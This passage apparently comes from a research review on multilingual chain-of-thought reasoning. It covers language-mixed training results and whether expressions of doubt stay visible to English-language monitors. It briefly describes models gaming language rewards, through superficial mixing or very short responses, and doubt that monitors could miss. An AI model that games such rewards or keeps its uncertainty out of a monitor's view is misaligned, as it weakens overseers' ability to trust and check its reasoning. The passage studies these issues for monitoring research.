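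### Mixing languages on purpose

A developer can also train a model to use each language for a different part of the work. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, did this for Korean. They prompted Qwen3-32B to reason in English but leave names, quotations and key terms in Korean, then trained smaller models only on traces in which 5% to 20% of the characters were Korean. They wanted to avoid mistranslating the question while keeping the model's stronger reasoning in English.

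The table shows two models' scores after training on each kind of trace. The culture test covers Korean language, history and general culture, and the exam test covers many school and professional subjects.

| Model | Test | English traces | Korean traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Exams | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
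| Kanana-1.5-8B | Culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Exams | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

Mixed traces gave the best score in five of the six comparisons. The two exam gains over English are under one point and may be noise, because Son and colleagues ran each of these evaluations only once. The advantage over Korean-only traces is much larger, especially in mathematics.

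A mixture like this could suit a monitor better than spontaneous switching, because most of the logic is in English and the Korean parts show which words of the question the model is relying on. But the filter counts characters without checking what they express. A trace that is 10% Korean could still express doubt only in Korean, so an English monitor would need help with those passages.

### Whether doubt stays visible

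None of the language rewards above depends on how much certainty the model expresses. In Chinese, 答案可能是12 ("the answer may be 12") and 答案是12 ("the answer is 12") both count as fullyChinese, and if the answer is correct, both earn the same reward. A high consistency score is therefore no evidence that a model has kept its expressions of doubt.

Models can satisfy a language check without really reasoning in that language. Zhijun Wang and colleagues show a Thai example in which line after line opens with Thai text and continues with formulas and fragments of English. They found that checks on a whole response are easier to satisfy this way than checks on each step. Their own check removes the formulas and then labels each line, which makes this harder, but it could still miss an English hedge inside a Thai line. A model could also earn a language bonus by writing very little, so *Cross-lingual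 Collapse* gives one of its bonuses only to responses above a minimum length.

Some evidence also suggests that reasoning itself changes with the language. Saji and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in QwQ-32B's traces: setting subgoals, checking results, abandoning a failed approach and working backwards from the goal. All four were more common when the model reasoned in English. A model would naturally express doubt when checking a result or abandoning an approach, so a native-language trace may contain fewer doubts even though its answer is more likely to be wrong. A monitor that treats a lack of expressed doubt as confidence would then accept more errors. But GPT-4o-mini may be worse at recognising these behaviours in other languages, which would exaggerate the difference.

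The types of error also change with the reasoning language. Barua and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of R1-Distill-Llama-70B on AIME problems. When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of its errors came from faulty reasoning steps and 0.7% from failures in producing text, such as endless repetition. When it reasoned in the question's language, the figures were 34.4% and 11.3%. A monitor can detect repetition without understanding the language. In Telugu, however, misunderstood concepts accounted for 28% of the errors, twice their share with English traces, and a trace may show no hesitation when it applies a misunderstood concept.

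*Think Natively* rewards the content of the trace, using a language model as a judge to compare each native-language trace with the trained model's own English reasoning and reward agreement between them. This could discourage traces that only look right. It could also carry English hedging habits into other languages, or ignore hedges if the judge compares only the steps.

No published study appears to have measured expressions of doubt in the same model before and after imposing a language. A direct test would give a model the same questions with and without a prefix that imposes the language, and have native speakers mark every expression of doubt in the traces. Researchers could then compare how well those expressions predict wrong answers in each condition, using questions of similar difficulty for the model so that a change in accuracy does not distort the result. A probe on the model's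 activations could help show whether a missing expression of doubt means the model was more certain or only wrote less about its uncertainty.
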